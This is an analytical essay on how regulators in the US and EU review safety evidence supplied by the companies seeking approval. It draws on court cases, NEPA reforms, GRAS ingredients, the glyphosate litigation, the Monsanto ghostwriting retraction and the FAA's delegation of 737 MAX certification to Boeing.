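The leading case on the arbitrary-or-capricious test is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The road safety regulator had dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Carmakers planned to comply almost entirely with automatic belts that people could detach, and the regulator doubted that these would save many lives. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the regulator had not considered simply requiring airbags. It had let the industry's plans limit the options it examined. Under the test, an agency must look at the relevant data, address the important aspects of the problem and connect the facts rationally to its choice.

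Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, wrote in 1984 that the two tests require the same amount of factual support. Suppose a company submits twelve studies of a wood preservative, and one shows enlarged livers in rats. If the agency approves the product without mentioning the enlarged livers, a court will probably send the decision back. If the agency explains that the livers returned to normal once dosing stopped, the court will probably uphold the decision, even if the company supplied both the finding and the explanation.

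The whole record also contains only what reached the agency, so if the company ran a thirteenth study and hid it, the judges will normally never see it. An outsider can force the agency to respond by submitting a contrary study in time, but only if the outsider has such a study.

### Deference on technical questions

Judges are especially reluctant to overrule agencies on science. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), makers of lead additives challenged an EPA rule that cut the lead in gasoline, arguing that the agency needed proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit, which hears many challenges to federal agencies, upheld the rule five to four. It said that its judges were not chemists, biologists or statisticians, and that their job was to hold the agency to "certain minimal standards of rationality". The EPA could rely on many suggestive studies even though none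 settled the question.

The judges' deference in that case allowed the agency to protect the public despite the industry's objections. If they had insisted on a conclusive study, the manufacturers could have kept selling lead additives until someone produced one. But deference also makes an agency's decision harder to challenge when the agency has accepted a manufacturer's studies too easily.

Yellin's *Science, Technology, and Administrative Government* (1983) criticised what he called the "super-deferential" approach. He argued that agencies' mathematical and biological models had already moved their reasoning away from ordinary experience and beyond the reach of judges without technical training, and that special deference did not encourage the reasoned decisions on which the legitimacy of modern administration depends. He also doubted that a separate panel of experts could settle the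 technical questions, because deciding how much proof to require involves ethical choices. His example of expertise without outside checks was the Atomic Energy Commission, whose highly skilled staff ran both military and commercial nuclear programmes. Later investigations found that the Commission had neglected quality control and reactor operator training.

The usual defence of judicial deference is that the agency has expertise the court lacks. This is a good reason for judges not to redo the work of the agency's experts, but it does not apply if officials took the company's analysis on trust, because then nobody in government applied that expertise.

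### The Storm King and Greene County cases

Two cases from New York set limits on how passive an agency may be. In the first, the utility Consolidated Edison wanted to build the world's largest pumped storage plant at Storm King Mountain on the Hudson River. The plant would pump river water up to a reservoir when demand for electricity was low and generate power from the water flowing back down when demand was high. Federal law allowed the Federal Power Commission to license the plant only if it was the project best suited to a comprehensive plan for the river, so the Commission had to compare it with alternatives.

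In January 1965 a consumer group offered the testimony of Alexander Lurkis, an engineer with 39 years' experience. Lurkis had studied the company's system and proposed gas turbines, which he said would save its customers $132 million. The commission refused to hear him because the offer came too late, although it did not issue the licence until March. When opponents offered the testimony again in April, the commission dismissed it as at best a disagreement between experts. Apart from general statements by company officials, the record contained fewer than ten pages of direct testimony on turbines, from a witness with no first-hand knowledge of the company's system.

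In *Scenic Hudson Preservation v. Fed. Power* (1965), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court that covers New York, set aside a licence granted by the Federal Power Commission. The court said that an agency claiming to represent the public may not act as "an umpire blandly calling balls and strikes", but must itself inquire into all the relevant facts and see that the record is complete.

Part of that duty came from the commission's planning role, so it does not automatically bind every agency. It also proved hard to enforce. The commission held new hearings and granted another licence, and the Second Circuit rejected the challenges to it in *Scenic Hudson Preservation Conference v. Federal Power Comm'n* (1971). When the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1972, a dissenting justice objected that the commission had mainly considered alternatives the project's opponents had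 proposed and had generated none of its own. Consolidated Edison gave up the plant in a settlement in 1980.

By then federal agencies also had duties under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970 and requires a detailed statement of a major project's environmental effects before an agency approves it. The Power Authority of the State of New York wanted to run a power line through Greene County, along a strip about 35 miles long and 150 feet wide. Under the Federal Power Commission's rules, the applicant wrote the statement. The commission checked that it was in the proper form and sent it to other agencies for comment. The Power Authority began its statement by declaring that the line would have no significant adverse impact on the environment.

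In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the Second Circuit held that the commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by using the applicant's environmental statement in place of its own. The court warned that an applicant was likely to build "self-serving assumptions" into such a document. The commission replied that its staff had done field research and would testify at the hearings, but the court held that scattered testimony could not replace a single coherent analysis that others could examine. It also noted that opponents often lack the money and expertise to produce such an analysis, though it declined to order anyone to pay their costs.

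The court let the commission keep collecting information from the applicant and consulting other agencies about it, but objected to the commission substituting the applicant's analysis for its own. The applicant was a public body, so the court's concern about self-interest did not depend on a profit motive.

### Applicants that write their own environmental statements

In 2023, Congress amended Title 42 of the U.S. Code to require agencies to have procedures that let a project's sponsor prepare its own environmental statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must "independently evaluate" the document and "take responsibility for the contents". It therefore no longer has to write the analysis itself, but it still can't check only the form, as the commission did in *Greene County*.

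The statute does not specify what an independent evaluation involves. If a quarry company reports that its pit will lower the neighbours' wells by 20 centimetres, one official might confirm that the report has a chapter on groundwater. Another might rerun the company's model with rainfall from a dry year and find a drop of two metres. Both could call their work an evaluation, but only the second official would have learned anything that the company had not chosen to report.

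The agency also has less time for such work than before. The 2023 amendment gives agencies two years to complete a full statement. Another provision, the U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews*, cuts the limit to one year for sponsors that pay 125% of the expected cost. If a sponsor writes the statement itself, the fee is based mainly on the agency's cost of supervising the work. The fee does not depend on approval, so it gives officials no direct reason to approve the project. The shorter deadline is more worrying, because the sponsor's drafting time counts toward the same year.

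The Supreme Court has made it harder to win a lawsuit over a poor environmental impact statement. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The federal railway regulator had written a 3,600-page statement but had not fully analysed the effects of the extra drilling and refining that the line might encourage. An appeals court cancelled the approval, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent. Five justices said courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on a statement's scope and detail. Three others agreed only with the result.

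Under the opinion, an approval may also stand despite a deficient statement, unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project had the statement included more. When the sponsor wrote the statement, opponents will find this hard to show, because they need some idea of what a missing analysis would have found, and the sponsor may be the only party able to pay for that analysis.

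*Seven County* was about the scope of an environmental impact statement, not about who wrote it. The statute requires an agency to evaluate a sponsor's document, so a court could still find that the agency had failed to evaluate it at all. The Court also stressed that NEPA only prescribes a procedure. Pesticide and drug laws set standards that a product must meet, so leaving out a toxicity study can matter more under them than leaving out a chapter on refineries did in *Seven County*. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the ruling clarified the old standard, modified it or created a new one.

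Agencies have been rewriting their procedures since then. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) confirmed the repeal of the government-wide regulations, so each agency now relies largely on its own. The Department of the Interior (2026) moved most of its procedures from the Code of Federal Regulations to a handbook. According to WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026), a law firm's summary, the department's bureaus may decide whether to ask for public comment.

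The Department of Agriculture went further in what it lets applicants write. Some kinds of project are exempt from a full review because an agency has decided in advance that they normally do little harm. WilmerHale's *US Department of Agriculture Finalizes Updated NEPA Procedures* (2026) reports that an applicant may prepare the document finding that its own project qualifies for this exemption. An error in that document could do more damage than an error in a full statement, because it could prevent the full statement from being written.

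In *What's Left of NEPA?*, Farber (2026) argues that the act has been dramatically weakened over three years and finds it remarkable that reformers still prioritize weakening it further. Reformers argue that strict review is expensive. In *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, Bagley (2026) finds that most of the cost of federal permits comes from what agencies and developers do to guard against losing in court, although the available studies do not allow a reliable estimate of the total. If Bagley is right, stricter judges might cause agencies to write longer impact statements without better checks of the company's work. An agency could rerun the quarry's groundwater model in a few days, but writing a statement to survive every possible lawsuit could take years.

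### Keeping the decision and rubber-stamping

The Constitution also limits the power that the government may hand over to private parties. A 1935 law allowed the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal to agree on maximum working hours with representatives of more than half the miners, and the agreement bound the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck this down because it let some companies regulate others whose interests might conflict with theirs.

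Congress tried again in 1937 with a law under which boards of coal producers would propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the producers worked under the commission's supervision and the commission set the prices.

The Court applied the same distinction in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecommunications companies to subsidise services for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit body forecasts how much the fund will need, and the commission uses the forecast to set the charge. The challengers called the commission a rubber stamp. Under the commission's rules, a forecast counts as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld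 the scheme by six votes to three, holding that the private body only gives advice and that the commission remains in control.

Private parties may gather facts, make forecasts and recommend decisions, as long as a public authority has real power to decide otherwise. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private body write the safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could only check that the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress responded by giving the commission the power to change the rules.

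An ordinary product approval easily passes this test, because the company only submits its dossier and recommends approval, and the agency can refuse. But the test covers only officials' power to refuse, and someone who lives beside a sprayed field also wants to know whether they considered the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), traders at a Kansas City stockyard complained that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that whoever decides must consider the evidence, although assistants may sift and summarise it. When the dispute returned in 1941, however, the Court said that the traders' lawyers should never have questioned the Secretary about how he had studied the record. An outsider will therefore rarely be able to prove that an official broke the law by signing a dossier unread.

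An agency that approves 98 applications in 100 may be rubber-stamping them, or it may be so strict that companies submit only their best products. The approval rate is therefore less informative than whether officials asked for raw data, found mistakes, changed the conditions of an approval and gave reasons the company had not supplied.

An agency could also test its reviewers by planting serious errors in 20 practice dossiers. Suppose they approve 90% of sound dossiers. If they catch 18 of the 20 bad ones, they are nine times as likely to approve a sound dossier as a bad one (a likelihood ratio of 9). If they catch only two, they approve bad dossiers as often as sound ones, so their approval adds no evidence to the company's own claims. A court applying the Supreme Court's test would find that the agency had kept the power to decide in both cases.

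### Access to the data behind a rule

Outsiders who see the evidence in time can catch some of what officials miss. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement manufacturers challenged the EPA's emission limits for new plants. The agency had relied on tests but disclosed how it had carried them out only after issuing the limits. The D.C. Circuit sent the rule back to the agency, holding that an agency should not base a rule on crucial data that only it has seen. The manufacturers benefited in this case, but the principle equally entitles a neighbour or a university toxicologist to see company studies on which a proposed rule depends.

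The legal basis for this duty is uncertain. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish the substance of a proposed rule, or a description of the issues, and to accept comments, but it doesn't mention data. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to impose procedures beyond those in the statute. Brett Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge and later the author of the *Seven County* opinion, argued in 2008 that the *Portland Cement* rule was inconsistent with the act's text. His colleagues applied the rule anyway and ordered the FCC to release redacted parts of staff studies, reasoning that people can't comment usefully on evidence they haven't seen. That is a good argument about the statute's purpose, but the present Supreme Court might not accept it.

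Congress could remove the doubt by writing the duty into the law, as it did in 1977 for many rules under the Clean Air Act. The *Portland Cement* duty also applies to general rules, but the approval of a single product is a different kind of proceeding, in which the public's access to data depends on the particular statute. American pesticide law, for example, opens most safety data to the public only once the EPA has registered the product, by which time farmers may already be using it.

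### Ingredients that companies declare safe

All these protections depend on an agency making a decision. No agency decides anything when a manufacturer concludes for itself that a food ingredient is generally recognised as safe and so needs no approval. Congress created this exemption in 1958, which spared the FDA from approving vinegar and salt, but companies also use it for new ingredients. Under a rule that the FDA completed in 2016, companies can choose whether to tell the agency about their conclusions.

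If a company concludes that an ingredient is generally recognized as safe and doesn't tell the FDA, a court has no record to review and no agency reasoning to call arbitrary. Consumer groups argued that the FDA had unlawfully delegated its job to companies. In 2021 a federal court in New York ruled against them, in part because the FDA can still act against an ingredient that it thinks does not qualify. The agency can use that power only on ingredients it knows about.

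*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner et al., 2013) examined 451 safety conclusions that companies had voluntarily sent to the FDA, so it did not cover those they chose not to send. Manufacturers' employees made 22% of the 451, employees of consulting firms that the manufacturers chose made 13%, and panels picked by the manufacturers or their consultants made the rest.

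In 2022 nearly 400 people reported falling ill after eating a frozen lentil dish. Investigators suspected one of its ingredients, tara flour, which is made from the seeds of a South American tree. The FDA reviewed the flour and announced in 2024 that it had too little evidence to regard the flour as generally recognised as safe. If the law had required approval before the flour was used, someone would have had to produce that evidence before anyone ate the dish.

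The best defence of the exemption is that Congress chose it, and that the FDA could not review every trivial ingredient. This defence is stronger for vinegar, whose safety anyone can look up, than for a new substance that only the manufacturer's own experts have assessed. The FDA's rules require general recognition to rest on generally available scientific information, and it is hard to see how experts at large could recognise the safety of something they don't know is in food.

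In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of companies declaring ingredients safe without notifying the agency. The agency's published plans later that year included a proposed rule to make notices mandatory. Under such a rule, the FDA would learn which new ingredients were in food and who had judged them safe. But a company could still sell an ingredient on its own judgement unless it also had to wait for the agency's answer.

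## European law and the glyphosate studies

American judges mostly ask whether an agency reasoned properly and kept the power to decide. In 2017 a French criminal court asked the European Union's judges whether the approval of a pesticide can be impartial when the company that wants to sell it has run all the tests.

The question arose from the prosecution of Mathieu Blaise and 20 other people, who went into shops in Ariège, in south-western France, on 27 September 2016 and damaged cans of weed killer containing glyphosate and some glass display cases. They pleaded necessity and the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a possible danger before they have proof of it. They said they had wanted to warn shops and customers and to protect public health. The prosecutor did not oppose their request to consult the EU's judges. The Court of Justice of the European Union's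 *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-616/17* (2019), a press release, explains that he might have chosen not to prosecute if the products turned out to pose a potential risk.

*Glyphosate as an active substance authorized under EU pesticide regulations* (de Sadeleer, 2021) describes the two stages in which EU law controls pesticides. The European Commission first approves an active substance, such as glyphosate, for the whole Union. Each member state then decides whether to authorise products that contain it, such as Roundup. In the first stage, one member state assesses the company's dossier and writes a draft report. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) gives its own conclusion, the Commission proposes a decision, and a committee votes on it.

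The French court asked whether this system respects the precautionary principle when applicants, "who may be biased in their presentation", conduct the tests alone, without independent counter-analysis. It also asked about secrecy, the combined effects of a product's ingredients, and the lack of long-term tests on finished products.

### What the authorities have to do

In *Case C-616/17* (2019), usually called *Blaise*, fifteen judges of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, upheld the pesticide regulation. They reasoned first that the applicant bears the burden of proving that its substance meets the legal standard, and so has to supply the tests. They thought this helped precaution because it means that nobody presumes a pesticide to be harmless. However, the burden of proof does not determine who should choose the laboratory.

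The judges then denied that the rules let a company win approval with biased studies. A dossier must name each study's owner and whoever carried it out. The company must validate its methods for measuring the substance and its residues, and further regulations list the data it must provide. For some requirements on finished products, the authorities may accept only "official or officially recognised tests".

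The regulation requires the member state to make an "independent, objective and transparent assessment", and the Court of Justice's judgment sets out what this requires of the officials who read the file. They may not rely on a study unless the applicant shows that a reliable institution carried it out with methods that comply with accepted scientific principles. If the applicant has not shown this, officials must ask for more information. They must take account of relevant evidence from other sources that might contradict the applicant's. They must use the most reliable data and the latest international research, and may not give "preponderant weight" to the applicant's studies "in all cases". If the applicant still hasn't proved its case, officials must refuse the application, without needing a second assessment.

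Suppose a company submits a rat study in which a new fungicide did no harm to the kidneys, and a university reports kidney damage in mice. Officials are not allowed to set the mouse study aside just because the company's study followed an official guideline. They can prefer the rat study if they have a scientific reason, such as its use of more animals. If they cannot tell which study is right, the company should lose, because it bears the burden of proof.

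The words "in all cases" leave officials considerable discretion. An authority could favour the company's studies in nineteen cases out of twenty and still comply, as long as it weighed the other studies. Even so, the judgment is more specific about what an independent assessment involves than the American statute on environmental reviews is.

The judges also listed ways other information can reach the authorities. The applicant must add peer-reviewed articles from the previous ten years to its dossier. Other member states receive the draft report, EFSA can consult experts, and the Commission can reopen an approval at any time if new science gives it reason to. The judges concluded that, given these provisions, the legislature had made no manifest error by not systematically requiring an independent counter-analysis.

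### A judgment on the rules, not on glyphosate

Manifest error is difficult for a challenger to prove. The Court of Justice reasoned that the legislature had to balance several aims in a complex field, so judges should intervene only if it had gone plainly wrong. The Court also held that the validity of a general rule depends on the rule itself and not on what happened in one case, so any mistakes in the approval of glyphosate could not by themselves make the regulation invalid. The Court therefore did not find that glyphosate is safe, or that the officials who approved it had assessed the studies independently.

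Paulini (2020), in *Fact or Fiction?*, objects that the judges stated a requirement and then failed to apply it. They said that precaution requires a legal framework that gives the authorities sufficient information to assess the risks. But in considering the company's studies, they listed the regulation's safeguards without asking whether a biased applicant could still leave officials short of information. On another question, they found it "not clearly evident" that the legal criteria were insufficient. Paulini says they should have asked whether the criteria were clearly sufficient. The difference matters most when nobody knows whether a safeguard works, because the regulation then passes the judges' test but fails Paulini's.

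Paulini also complains that the judges read the regulation "in a vacuum", without regard to how officials apply it. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, agrees that the problem lies in how officials apply the regulation, but thinks the judges could not have addressed it because a challenge to legislation does not extend to its implementation. She reports that a committee of the European Parliament complained that national authorities had too few staff and too little money. By her account, these authorities also rely too heavily on the EU's earlier assessment of the active substance when they assess a product, so they will probably miss whatever that assessment missed.

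Leonelli is persuasive about the remedy. Striking down the regulation would have removed the legal basis for many approvals at once, as Paulini acknowledges. But how the regulation had worked in practice still had some legal relevance. Eleanor Sharpston, the advocate general who advised the judges, wrote that concerns about glyphosate would count if they were representative of "a systemic and fundamental failure". The judges could have considered whether anyone had shown such a failure and still upheld the regulation.

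### When the applicant has the only evidence

The duty to consider contrary evidence has little effect when no such evidence exists. The literature on glyphosate is enormous, but Paulini quotes the European Parliament's observation that for new active substances the applicant's own studies are normally the only data available. A search for published articles will find nothing on a substance that nobody outside the company has handled. The other member states and EFSA also review the evidence, but they work from the same file.

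Suppose the maker of a new fungicide runs five long-term mouse studies and submits the four that went well. Reputable laboratories ran all four using accepted methods, so officials may rely on them. If one of the four contains a statistical mistake that each reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten reviewers working separately will notice it. But reviewers have almost no chance of learning about the fifth study from the file, no matter how many of them read it.

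According to the Court of Justice's press release, Sharpston thought the regulation already prevented applicants from picking the data they prefer, because it requires a complete dossier. However, a dossier is complete when it contains the required information on each point in the data requirements. The file on the fungicide has four long-term mouse studies, so an official checking it against the list would find no gap. The power to refuse an application does not help much either, since officials use it when they have doubts, and four clean studies give them no reason to doubt.

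The company can also leave out a whole question, such as whether the finished product is toxic over the long term. Farmers spray mixtures, but the earlier comparison of genetic damage tests showed that much of the EPA's attention went to pure glyphosate. The Court of Justice accepted that the regulation does not list long-term tests for finished products. But it held that officials may authorise a product only if the applicant shows that it has no delayed harmful effect on health, and that "cursory tests" cannot show this. De Sadeleer concludes that applicants must now submit tests of a product's long-term toxicity and of the combined effects of its active substances. Sharpston had been more cautious, pointing out that long-term tests cost money and make farmers wait longer for products, and that the legislature could weigh this against safety. Leonelli notes that the detailed data rules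 did not require companies to assess the long-term toxicity of products. A company that follows those rules could therefore submit less than de Sadeleer thinks the judgment requires, unless national officials ask for the rest.

### Who may read the studies

Outside experts can look for what officials missed, but only if they can see the file. The Court of Justice conceded in *Blaise* that more openness might lead to an even better assessment, because the public could then argue against an approval. It nevertheless found the existing rules adequate. EFSA must publish a summary of the dossier without delay, as well as the member state's draft report. A company that wants to keep something secret must give verifiable evidence that disclosure might harm its commercial interests, although the law normally presumes such harm for a few matters, such as how it makes the substance. (American pesticide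 law, by contrast, opens most safety data only after registration.)

A toxicologist who wants to recount the tumours needs the full study report rather than a summary. In 2014 a Mr Tweedale asked EFSA for two toxicity studies used to set the acceptable daily intake of glyphosate. A Green member of the European Parliament and three colleagues asked for parts of the cancer studies. EFSA refused both requests, citing the commercial interests of the studies' owners, and the applicants had to go to court in two separate cases to establish a right to the material.

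The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled against EFSA in both cases on 7 March 2019. Agence Europe's *EFSA should have published toxicity and carcinogenicity studies of glyphosate* sets out the reasoning. Under EU law, an institution cannot cite commercial interests to withhold information that "relates to emissions into the environment". EFSA argued that the studies did not deal with actual emissions. The judges replied that farmers release glyphosate into the environment in normal use and that residues remain in plants, water and food. In their view, the public is entitled to know how much is emitted and what the long-term consequences are.

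The rulings gave outsiders a strong right, but the judgment came five years after Tweedale's request, and the EU had renewed its approval of glyphosate in the meantime. The argument also works only for things that people release into the environment, so it would not help somebody who wanted to read the studies on a heart valve. The disputes have continued. Eccles and Brzeziński (2026) report in *EU Commission loses another court case over pesticide doc access* that in March 2026 the General Court ruled for ClientEarth, an environmental law group, over documents on pesticide approvals that the Commission had refused to release in 2021.

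### A register of studies

Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 2021, deals with some of these problems before anyone has to sue. EFSA must now publish the studies and data that support an application. Companies must also notify EFSA of any study they commission or carry out to support an application, giving its title, its scope and the laboratory. Paulini takes this duty as a sign that the legislature recognised the danger of companies leaving out unfavourable results.

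If the fungicide's maker had notified the register of all five mouse studies, an official with only four on file would know that one was missing and could ask for it. The register does for a dossier what the complete log did for the company that ran its test twenty times. But a company might keep a pilot study off the register by calling it research for its own purposes, and the register came too late to cover most of the work on glyphosate.

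The regulation also lets the Commission ask EFSA to commission its own studies to verify the evidence in "exceptional circumstances of serious controversies or conflicting results". The Commission had been prepared to propose this exception in its reply to the citizens' initiative. Glyphosate seems to qualify easily. A new fungicide known only from its maker's studies probably would not, because a conflict requires a second set of results and a controversy requires someone outside the company to have examined the substance. The power is therefore hardest to use for substances with little independent evidence. A legislature that wanted to close this gap could have EFSA repeat one or two studies for a random sample of new substances, whether or not anyone had complained.

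Paulini cites Arcuri and Hendlin, who call the regulation a first step that does not meet the citizens' demands. Companies still commission nearly all the studies.

### Renewals, extensions and the courts

EU approvals expire, which should periodically put the burden of proof back on the company. The first approval of glyphosate took effect in 2002 and was due to end in June 2012, but it ran until December 2017, when the Commission renewed it for five years. In December 2022, with the next assessment unfinished, the Commission added another year. In November 2023 it renewed the approval until 15 December 2033.

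The extra year led to a court case. The law allows such an extension only if the delay has causes "beyond the control of the applicant". The Aurelia Stiftung, a German foundation that works to protect bees, argued that gaps in the company's data had helped cause the delay, and asked the Commission to reconsider. The Commission refused, saying that the application had been complete, requests for further information were normal, and the large volume of material showed how diligent the applicant had been.

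In *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), the General Court annulled that refusal because the Commission had not properly examined whether the applicant had caused or contributed to the delay, for instance by supplying data of inadequate quality. The Commission had to examine this concretely even if the applicant had met every deadline. The court did not find that the applicant was at fault.

Whether extensions are automatic matters for the burden of proof. Suppose a company earns €50 million a year from a weed killer, and its renewal dossier has a gap that will take a year to fill. If extensions are automatic, the company earns another €50 million while it fills the gap. If the Commission has to ask who caused the delay, the company has a reason to fill the gap before applying.

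The judgment has had little practical effect so far. In a statement carried by APA-OTS's *Glyphosat* (2026), the foundation says that the Commission declined to reconsider the matter in July 2026, saying that the later ten-year renewal had made this unnecessary. The foundation sued again in September. The Commission has a point, because nobody can now withdraw an extension that ended in 2023. But the General Court had already held that the foundation kept an interest in the case, because the Commission was likely to apply the same reading of the law to other substances.

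Several groups are also challenging the 2023 renewal. According to Agence Europe's *PAN Europe to lodge an appeal before EU Court of Justice*, the Commission rejected a request by Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe and five partners to review the renewal. The six groups then went to court. The French group Agir pour l'Environnement reports in *Glyphosate : une décision juridique portée disparue ?* (2026) that the General Court heard its separate challenge in April 2026 and had not ruled by the end of October. Until the court rules, it remains open whether the officials who renewed glyphosate did what *Blaise* requires.

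A case about another pesticide suggests how strict the judges may be. In 2021 the Commission renewed its approval of cypermethrin, an insecticide highly toxic to bees. PAN Europe's *EU highest Court declares toxic insecticide cypermethrin illegally re-approved*, an account by the group that brought the case, says EFSA could not identify a safe use under realistic conditions. The Commission relied on measures to reduce the risk, including a 99% cut in spray drift. The General Court accepted this in 2024, but on appeal the Court of Justice did not. By the group's account, the judges held that the Commission must explain in detail why it renews a substance despite critical concerns raised by EFSA, and cannot rely on protective measures that nobody has shown to be realistic.

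In that case the independent assessors had found a problem in the file, and the danger was that the Commission would approve the substance anyway. The duty to give detailed reasons helps because it forces the Commission to say where it disagrees with its own scientists. Environmental groups gained the right to challenge EU pesticide approvals in this way only in 2021. They must first ask the Commission to review its decision, and can go to court if it refuses.

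### A published review and its hidden authors

The judges in *Blaise* counted published science among the checks on a company's studies, but a company can influence that literature too. In late 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 article by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which had concluded that Roundup does not pose a health risk to humans. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) traces the retraction to emails that emerged from a lawsuit in 2017. In one, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by "us doing the writing", while outside scientists would "just edit & sign their names". The employee recalled that the company had handled the 2000 article the same way.

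Nothing happened to the article for eight years, until two scholars, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, found that it was among the 0.1% most cited articles on glyphosate and asked the journal to retract it. The editor, Martin van den Berg, said that nobody had brought the matter to him before. In his retraction notice, he objected to the apparent role of Monsanto employees as unnamed co-writers. U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* quotes a passage of the notice in which he also said that the article's conclusions rested "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" although other studies existed.

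Bayer, which now owns Monsanto, replies that the acknowledgements thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. Williams's college investigated in 2017 and found no evidence that he had broken its policy on ghostwriting. In 2026 Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, called for the journal to reverse the retraction. The 66 authors, some of whom work or have worked for chemical companies and consultancies, say that the notice identifies no scientific flaw. The missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, which the article had disclosed, and later reviewers who saw them reached similar conclusions. (One of those reviewers, Helmut Greim, is among the 66.)

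They are right that the retraction is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. Their answer on authorship is weaker, because thanking a company's scientists for their help does not tell readers that those scientists wrote the text. Suppose a reader who knows only what Monsanto says thinks its product is 75% likely to be safe, and then finds a review by three outside experts. If such experts would endorse 90% of safe products and 30% of unsafe ones, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability to 90%. If the company wrote the review, it would have endorsed the product either way, so her estimate should stay at 75%.

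The deception mattered less to regulators than to readers outside the agencies. Borgert and colleagues point out that agencies assess the original studies rather than rely on others' reviews. They also note that EFSA concluded in 2017 that ghostwriting of the article would not have changed its assessment. The US EPA has said that its new assessment of glyphosate will not rely on the article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). But people outside the agencies could not obtain the original studies for years, so they had to depend on articles like this one to judge whether the officials were right.

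## Company employees who act for the regulator

Companies supply the studies on drugs and pesticides, and officials judge them. In American aviation, company employees also do much of the judging. Before an airline can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, each part of the design must be found to meet the safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets the manufacturer's own engineers make most of these decisions on its behalf.

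### How the FAA borrows staff

A manufacturer has to show that its design complies with the rules, for example by bending a wing until it breaks. Someone acting for the FAA then has to decide whether it does. One Boeing engineer may run the test, and another may accept the result for the FAA.

The FAA uses the term "designees" for the engineers who accept results on its behalf. It used to appoint them one by one, and each dealt regularly with an FAA official. The FAA's rule *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005) created the present system, under which the agency authorises a company and the company runs a unit of designees.

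*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how Boeing employees acted for the FAA as designees. Boeing appointed and managed about 1,500 of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people, including 24 engineers, oversaw them. Designees mostly communicated with the FAA through Boeing managers, an arrangement meant to keep the agency from receiving too many questions.

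According to *Organization Designation Authorization*, a guide by the law firm Adams and Reese, the company pays the designees, but they answer to the FAA for their delegated work. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ); Airmen Certification (AC) Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) policy* (2026) calls them "legally distinct" from their employers while they do that work. They still depend on those employers for their salaries and benefits. An engineer who had worked at Boeing under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that designees used to know they would lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, but that this check had gone.

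The FAA issues the type certificate, which approves the design, and is supposed to make the findings on safety-critical or novel features itself. It can delegate the rest, and in 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, in a different position, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings set it off repeatedly on two nearly new aircraft, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and all 346 people on board the two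 aircraft died.

Boeing assumed that pilots would cope if the MCAS software malfunctioned, and federal guidance was based on their responding within four seconds. The company had reasons to doubt this. It mentioned MCAS to the FAA in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but, according to Insurance Journal (2020), did not emphasise it. The House committee pieced together much of the rest from internal emails.

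| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, as far as the committee could find |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, to avoid "a greater certification and training impact" | The description, but apparently not the reason for it |
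| March 2016 | Managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail further at low speeds | FAA test pilots knew, but the officials who approved pilot training did not |
| June 2016 | After a test flight, a designee raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor readings | Nothing |

Boeing had a financial reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million.

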